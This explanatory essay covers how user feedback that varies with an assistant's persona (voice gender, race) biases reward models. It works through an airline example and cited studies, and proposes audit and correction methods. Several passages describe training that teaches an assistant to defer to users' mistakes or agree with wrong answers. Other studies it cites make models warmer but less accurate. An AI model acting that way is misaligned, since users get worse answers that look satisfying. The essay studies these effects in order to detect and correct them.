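Kumar and colleagues found that reward models' biases don't always follow familiar prejudices. When two comments differed only in their opening statement, their legal-advice reward model preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black" to "I am white" about 79% of the time. It preferred "I am a woman" to no statement in 98.8% of cases. But reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset of machine-written replies preferred replies with no statement about gender, and they tended to favor "white" over "black".

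The underlying language models had different preferences before training on the Reddit data and similar ones afterward, so the data probably caused most of the bias. Reddit users never voted on comments with these statements added, so this doesn't mean they preferred advice from women or Black people. A personal statement may make a comment look more like something a person would write on Reddit. That could explain why the models preferred a statement to none on that data, but not why they preferred "woman" to "man".

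Whatever the cause, a policy trained with such a reward model could raise its score just by claiming an identity. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the effect on accuracy by adding random identity statements to the training pairs.

### When the gap depends on the reply

The comparisons that remove b do not remove an interaction. Suppose a customer insists that a non-refundable ticket is refundable. The assistant can firmly correct the customer or defer by saying the customer may be right. The correction is worth 0.8 and the deferential reply 0.5, but customers subtract 0.5 from their rating when a female voice is firm. In this example b is zero, to isolate the interaction.

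| | Firm correction | Deferential reply |
|---|---|---|
| Male voice | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Female voice | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average if 70% of sessions use the female voice | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Customers who compare a deferential reply with a correction, both in the female voice, prefer the deferential reply by 0.2, although the correction is better by 0.3. Subtracting one rating from the other doesn't remove the penalty, because it applies only to the correction.

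If the reward model and the policy both receive the persona, the policy learns to correct customers in the male voice and defer to them in the female one. With λ = 0.2 and a policy that starts out deferring half the time, deference would rise to 73% of replies in the female voice and fall to 18% in the male voice. Customers who hear the female voice would get worse answers but, judging by the ratings, they would seem to like those answers.

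If the training data don't record which voice was used, a reward model fitted to the ratings learns one average value for each reply. The firm correction averages 0.8 − 0.5f, where f is the share of sessions in the female voice. When f is over 60%, this average is below 0.5 and the policy learns to favor deference for everyone, including customers who heard the male voice, who preferred to be corrected. An assistant with a female default voice, as the main ones had in the 2010s, could easily have more than 60% of its sessions in that voice.

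Pairwise feedback can lower the threshold. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard pairwise training ranks replies by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a reply wins. This count depends on how often people prefer a reply, not how strongly. If every customer with the female voice chose deference and every customer with the male voice chose the correction, deference would win once more than half the sessions used the female voice. Real choices are less consistent, which moves the threshold in this example back toward 60%.

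Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an imaginary college-admissions assistant. Most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about a grant for low-income students, so it learns to mention the grant less, even to students who need it. In the airline's case, ratings of the more common voice would determine how the assistant behaves when it uses the less common one.

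The 0.5 penalty is hypothetical, and experiments give no reliable evidence of a penalty nearly that large. Leisten and Rieser found a small, barely significant interaction between voice and refusals, and Mahmood and Huang found no interaction in participants' ratings of apologies and compensation. But training can turn a small preference into a larger change in behavior.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through an example in which stress changes what paid raters prefer. The same algebra applies if a voice changes what users prefer. Suppose 20% of comparisons become 15 percentage points more likely to favor deference. The overall share favoring deference rises 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly scores deference 0.12 higher than the alternative. With a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.2, training would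 increase the share of deferential replies from 50% to about 65%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis and have no measurements from a real system.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimization favors the kind of reply that reward models score higher. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

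The experiment supports the prediction that training will push the airline's two voices in opposite directions if users reward different replies from each, although it didn't involve personas. The size of the change also depends on how the policy behaves before training. If 1% of replies in the female voice were deferential, the training that raised deference from 50% to 73% would raise it to only about 2.7%.

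Strong reactions to a few replies can affect a reward model more than mild preferences across many. The usual pairwise model depends on the average log-odds, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's wins to its losses. If one kind of reply loses 99% of the time in one pairing and wins 60% of the time in eleven others, the one pairing outweighs the eleven. So even if users were almost indifferent to firmness in a female voice on most topics, intense dislike of it on one topic could determine what the reward model learns.

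Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training will produce more agreement with users' mistakes when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They didn't test this, but most user feedback does come from the person who wrote the prompt. If they are right, a company that relies on such feedback would be rewarding deference even if the persona had no effect.

### When users reward warmth

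Users tend to find female agents somewhat warmer. If they came to expect warmth from a female persona and rated its curt replies lower, that would be an interaction too, between persona and tone, and training would make the persona warmer.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model to be warmer can make it less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

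The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Error rates for these models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. This suggests that the warm style, or something that came with it, caused the errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so a company that relied on those tests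 could easily miss the problem.

Asking for warmth in a prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training for it. Brennan and Cheong gave a set of 15 prompts to 17 characters, all running on the same model. The characters sounded very different, but all correctly answered the questions that had verifiable answers, although the set was too short to detect a small loss of accuracy. These results suggest that a warm persona is riskier if a company trains the warmth into the model than if it only describes the persona in a prompt. Brennan and Cheong cite the research on warmth training to warn that a female agent made warmer by a stereotype could also be less reliable.

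Ibrahim and colleagues didn't vary gender or voice, and they trained their models on rewritten text rather than user ratings. If users rewarded warmth equally in every persona, training on their ratings could make all the personas less accurate. A female persona would become less accurate than a male one only if users rewarded its warmth more, or if the company had already trained it to be warmer.

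### Evidence from deployed assistants

OpenAI and Meta have described how user feedback changed their models, but neither reported how ratings differed between personas. Researchers who measured such differences didn't train a model on the ratings. The sizes in the worked examples are therefore hypothetical. A company could test whether a rating gap changes what a model learns by assigning voices at random, training a separate model on the ratings for each voice, and comparing the models' responses to the same prompts.

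## How to detect and correct persona bias in user feedback

A company can test for bias more directly with an assistant than with human staff, because it can give the same answer in different voices. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence from an American restaurant chain that customers may discriminate by race and gender when they rate workers. But waiters also differ in skill and in the tables they serve, and the chain can't change a waiter's race while keeping the service the same.

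### A randomized audit

In a randomized persona audit, the airline randomly assigns each customer one of several voices and uses the same voice on later calls. The input to the model that writes the replies must not indicate the voice, or the model may word its replies differently for different voices. Customers may also talk differently to different voices, so conversations can diverge after the first reply. Calls with one question and one answer therefore give the cleanest comparison.

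If customers switch voices in their settings, the airline should still count their ratings under the voice it first gave them. Otherwise, each voice's average will leave out the people who disliked it and switched. Counting by the first voice slightly understates the gap in ratings between voices, but it keeps the groups comparable.

A recent listening test could serve as a model. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) used 120 remarks that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives. Six commercial speech systems each read the same words in eight voices, half of them female. Listeners heard the caller and then two versions of the reply. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and another chose the agent they would rather talk to. The main study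 collected 13,649 choices from 455 listeners.

Both when listeners judged how human a voice sounded and when they chose whom to talk to, ratings varied about three-quarters as much between voices within a system as between systems. Girard and colleagues didn't report how female voices compared with male ones, but with this much variation, an audit needs several voices of each gender. The results also depended on the question. Voices from one company, Rime, had a 68% chance of beating an average system on sounding human, but only a 49% chance when listeners chose whom to talk to. An audit should therefore use the same question as the product's rating button.

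The airline could analyze its ratings with a model such as

log-odds of a thumbs up = reply type + persona + (persona × reply type) + voice + customer

The persona term measures the average gap. The product term measures interactions, such as an extra penalty for refusals in a female voice. The last two terms account for individual voices that are unusually good or bad and for customers who rate generously or harshly.

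Detecting persona bias requires better records than most developers keep. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually contain the prompt, the replies and the rater's choice, but not always a reliable rater ID. An audit also needs records of the voice the airline assigned, the voice the customer heard, the type of reply and whether the call solved the problem. Measuring how often raters agree can't replace these records, because raters who share a bias will agree.

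A persona can change the outcome of a call without changing any rating, so the outcome matters. *Does Bot Gender Matter?* (2025) analyzed debt-collection calls by AI voicebots and found that female bots raised the odds that a debtor intended to repay by 28.3%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 56%. Unless the lender assigned the voices at random, though, the debtors who heard female voices may also have differed from those who heard male voices.

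The number of calls the airline needs depends on how many customers leave a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models. The table assumes a rate of 1%, two equally common personas and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect to detect | Ratings needed | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap of six points | 1,900 | 190,000 |
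| Average gap of two points | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| Interaction of six points, if half the rated replies are refusals | 7,700 | 770,000 |
| Interaction of six points, if 5% of the rated replies are refusals | 40,000 | 4 million |

These are minimums, because they assume that every rating comes from a different customer and ignore differences between voices of the same gender. A small airline could ask a random sample of customers for a rating or pay listeners to judge recordings. It should decide in advance which few interactions to test, since testing dozens of voices and reply types will produce some large differences by chance.

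### Comparing replies within a persona

The simplest correction is to have users compare two replies from the same persona, because the persona's average rating gap then cancels out. Scale AI's *Voice Showdown*, a public comparison of voice models, partly does this by always pairing voices of the same gender. Users hear two anonymous spoken answers to their question and pick one. Scale Labs says it matches gender because a voice's gender can influence the choice independently of the model's quality.

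Matching voices by gender still leaves differences in accent, apparent age and sound quality. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI* reports that the app switches users to the model they chose. This design may even encourage them to consider the voice. The airline could avoid differences between voices by using the same one for both answers.

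The main drawback of paired comparisons is that they take more of the customer's time, and few people who call about a refund want to hear two answers. They also don't remove persona bias that varies with the answer.

### Treating the persona as a variable

Customers give thumbs ratings one at a time, so the airline has to remove the gap by calculation. In the earlier example, the reward model wrongly preferred firm replies because the female voice, which lost 0.4 stars on everything, gave most of the soft ones. Separating the ratings by voice gives the right order:

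| | Firm reply | Soft reply |
|---|---|---|
| Male voice | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Female voice | 3.6 | 3.7 |

A reward model that takes the voice as an input can learn that the female voice lowers ratings by 0.4 stars and that soft replies raise them by 0.1 stars in either voice. The airline then enters the same voice for every new reply it scores for training, so the 0.4-star difference no longer affects how the replies compare.

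A cruder method is to subtract each voice's average from its ratings. With equal numbers of firm and soft replies, this would give soft replies a lead of 0.084 stars instead of 0.1, because the female voice's average partly reflects its larger share of the better replies. The error can be much larger if the voices do different jobs. If only the female voice handles lost luggage, for example, subtracting its average also removes the evidence that the luggage answers are bad.

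If there is an interaction, the airline also has to decide how much weight to give each voice's ratings. In the earlier example, customers penalized the female voice for firmly correcting their mistake. Scoring every reply as if the male voice had spoken it favors the correction over deference by 0.3, while weighting both voices equally favors it by only 0.05. The right choice depends on whether the airline considers the penalty legitimate, and statistics can't settle that.

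### Having replies re-rated without the persona

The airline could instead give new raters the transcript without the voice or name. This removes interactions as well as average gaps, unless the wording reveals the persona, as a dialect would.

Re-rating costs money, and the new raters know less than the customer did. They may not realize that the customer needed cash rather than credit, and they can't hear whether the assistant sounded impatient. If one standard voice read every reply, the raters would have audio, but their reactions to that voice would affect every score.

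AI raters are cheaper than human raters but have their own biases. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that compare speech recordings and found that the order of the clips affected their choices. In one set of comparisons, one model, GRM, picked the second clip in 91.6% of the cases where it picked a winner, while another, UniSRM, picked the first more often. Running every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

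Automatic scores of speech naturalness did even worse in Girard and colleagues' tests. Listeners judged the human actors more lifelike than any of the six systems, but all three scores ranked the actors last. None of the scores reliably predicted which agent listeners would rather talk to.

### Modeling who chooses to rate

A voice can also create a rating gap by changing who leaves a rating. Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied whichever voice they hear, but dissatisfied customers are 1.7 times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating with the first voice and 2.25 times as likely with the second. The first voice would get about 70% thumbs up and the second 64%, the same six-point gap as the airline's, with no difference in satisfaction.

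Ratings alone can't show what share of customers were satisfied, or how likely satisfied and dissatisfied customers were to leave a rating. Suppose 1,000 calls produce 30 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Perhaps half the customers were satisfied, and 6% of each group left a rating. Or perhaps 80% were satisfied, but only 3.75% of them left a rating, compared with 15% of the dissatisfied customers. Both explanations fit the data exactly, because there are three unknowns and only two counts.

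Morandi and Viswanathan correct for uneven rating rates with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with assumptions about what is likely. They assume that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, with a wide margin around both figures. The model estimates satisfaction separately for each topic of conversation, then weights the topics by their share of all conversations rather than their share of ratings.

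A test of the method used a public collection of replies that GPT-4 had scored. The scores were hidden, and simulated users were more likely to rate bad replies than good ones. In the main test, 62.5% of the replies were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. The method estimated that 55% of the replies were good, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%.

In tests with different amounts of selection bias, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 percentage points. According to the abstract, the uncorrected average was off by 25 to 43 points, but its lowest error in the detailed results was 2.5 points, in the test where satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave a rating. In that test, the correction increased the error to 12.5 points because it adjusted for a bias that did not exist.

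The method is too imprecise to measure most persona gaps. In 50 simulated runs, the range it produced always included the true value but was typically about 40 points wide. It also assumes that, within a topic, only the quality of a reply affects who rates it. To use it in a persona audit, the airline would have to add the persona and supply a separate assumption about how customers respond to each voice, which the airline doesn't know.

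The method also estimates average satisfaction without correcting individual labels, so the airline would need another step before using the results in training. It could make fewer assumptions by asking a random sample of customers for a rating and getting most of them to answer.

### Filtering out abusive sessions

If some users rate the assistant badly because they enjoy harassing it, a company can remove their sessions before training. This raises the average rating only slightly. In the earlier example, removing every abusive session would close a gap of half a point.

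The harm can be larger, because customers also swear when an assistant fails them. Suppose one voice is unclear and causes problems in 100 of 1,000 calls, while another causes problems in 50 of 1,000. If 40% of the affected customers swear and the airline deletes their calls, it loses 60 justified complaints. The measured problem rates fall from 10% and 5% to about 6% and 3%, which makes the unclear voice look better than it is.

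A narrower filter would remove only sessions in which the abuse began before the assistant's first reply. The airline could also keep hostile sessions but have new raters judge the replies. Either way, it should compare results with and without the filter.

### Changing the rating scale

The best evidence that a company can reduce racial bias in ratings comes from ratings of human workers. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) examines a home-services platform that switched from five stars to thumbs up or down without announcing the change. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and under the old system non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

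The rating gap behind this was small, with non-white workers averaging 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, which draws on 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings. White workers were 3.5 or 3.9 percentage points more likely to get five stars (the article gives both figures). After the switch, 95.9% of white workers' ratings and 95.4% of non-white workers' ratings were positive, and the income gap disappeared for new workers.

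The researchers argue that a five-star scale leaves room for subtle bias. *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*, from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, points out that a customer can give good work four stars and still consider that a good rating, whereas a thumbs down would mark the work as bad. In follow-up experiments, people with stronger racist beliefs rated non-white workers lower on the five-star scale, but these beliefs had less influence on thumbs ratings. Telling people to judge only whether the work was good or bad also reduced the bias, even on the five-star scale.

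The result may not carry over to assistants. Many already use thumbs, so their companies can't gain anything by switching. The platform's customers were also satisfied with nearly all the work, which left few borderline cases for a slight bias to affect. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a bias that produces a 3.7-point gap when 85% of ratings are at the top, as on the platform before the switch, produces a gap of about 1.6 points when 95% are positive. When 65% are positive, as in the airline example, the gap is about six points.

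The study also covered only male workers, so it provides no evidence about gender. The instruction to judge only the work may be more useful for assistants than the change of scale. An airline could ask "Did this answer your question?" instead of asking for a general reaction, then use its audit to test whether the gap shrinks.

### Neutral personas

A company could also try to avoid the problem by giving every user an assistant without an obvious gender, but this is hard to do. Even the ambiguous voice that Mahmood and Huang chose after a pilot study sounded fairly masculine to participants in their main experiment. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) reports that about half of the 4,600 people who evaluated Q, a voice designed to sound genderless, still heard it as male or female.

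Reina and colleagues showed 359 people nine computer-generated faces for a virtual assistant, of which three looked masculine, three feminine and three neutral. About a third of the participants were men, a third women and a third non-binary. The face's gender had no significant effect on likability, attractiveness, willingness to interact or the two stereotype measures, agency and communion (roughly, assertiveness and warmth).

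The neutral faces therefore had no gap to remove. The faces had no hair, clothes or makeup, so their masculine and feminine features may have been too subtle to trigger a stereotype. The researchers suspect that participants saw all the faces as somewhat male.

Non-binary participants rated every type of face lower than men and women did. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to interact averaged 2.77, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men. The researchers conclude that neutrality may do harm, and recommend diverse avatars that users can customize. But non-binary participants also gave low ratings to the masculine and feminine faces, so the result doesn't show that neutral faces are worse. The study didn't test customizable avatars.

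Using a single neutral persona would keep gaps between personas out of the ratings, but it would also leave the company with nothing to compare. If users disliked firm answers from an assistant they took to be a woman, training on their ratings would still teach it to defer, and the company could not find out why by auditing only one voice.

### Which gaps a company should remove

Some people see a preference for a voice as a legitimate taste. A customer who likes a low, calm voice harms nobody by choosing one. Some of these preferences have no obvious connection to gender or race. Listeners in a study by Girard and colleagues tended to prefer faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, and they preferred to talk to agents whose pitch varied more. A company that ignored every difference between voices would miss these ways to improve them.

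Others argue that people learn many of these tastes from a prejudiced society. Reina and colleagues, citing other research, say that mainstream users may at first call non-binary voices "strange" or "unintelligent" more because of cultural conditioning than because of how well the system works. The people who gave non-white workers lower ratings in Botelho and colleagues' experiments may also have believed they were judging the work. A company that kept only its highest-rated voices could also drop a Black-sounding voice that some customers prefer, because the majority rated it lower.

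The airline doesn't need to settle this before training when the gap is in average ratings. A refund answer is equally accurate in every voice, so the airline can let customers choose a voice and still exclude that preference from the reward.

Interactions are harder, because some users reasonably expect a character to behave in a certain way. Someone who chooses a grandmother as a companion may want to hear "dear" more often than someone who chooses a drill sergeant. A sensible test is whether following the preference would make the answers less accurate or useful. Agreeing with a customer who is wrong about a refund would do that, but calling the user "dear" would not.

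The test doesn't cover every use of a persona. *Does Bot Gender Matter?* attributes the female debt collectors' success to lower tension during the calls. A lender could defend using them because the calls are calmer for the debtor, while a critic could object that the lender profits from the stereotype of women as soothing.

A low rating is fair if a voice is harder to understand. If software blurs the flight numbers in an airline's Nigerian voice, only subtracting the rating gap would leave customers who hear that voice with worse service. The airline should fix the voice, but it should not count the low ratings against the wording of the replies, as a reward model given only transcripts would.

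To find out whether a voice is unclear, the airline can ask listeners to write down the flight number and the refund terms. This is more reliable than asking how clear the voice sounded, because a prejudiced listener may report trouble with speech they understood. In Jones and Zellou's experiment, students remembered the facts roughly equally well in both accents but rated the Spanish-accented tutors as less competent.

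The listeners should include people who find speech harder to follow. Girard and colleagues accepted only native English speakers who reported no hearing difficulties, and the fast speech those listeners preferred may be the hardest for other customers to understand.
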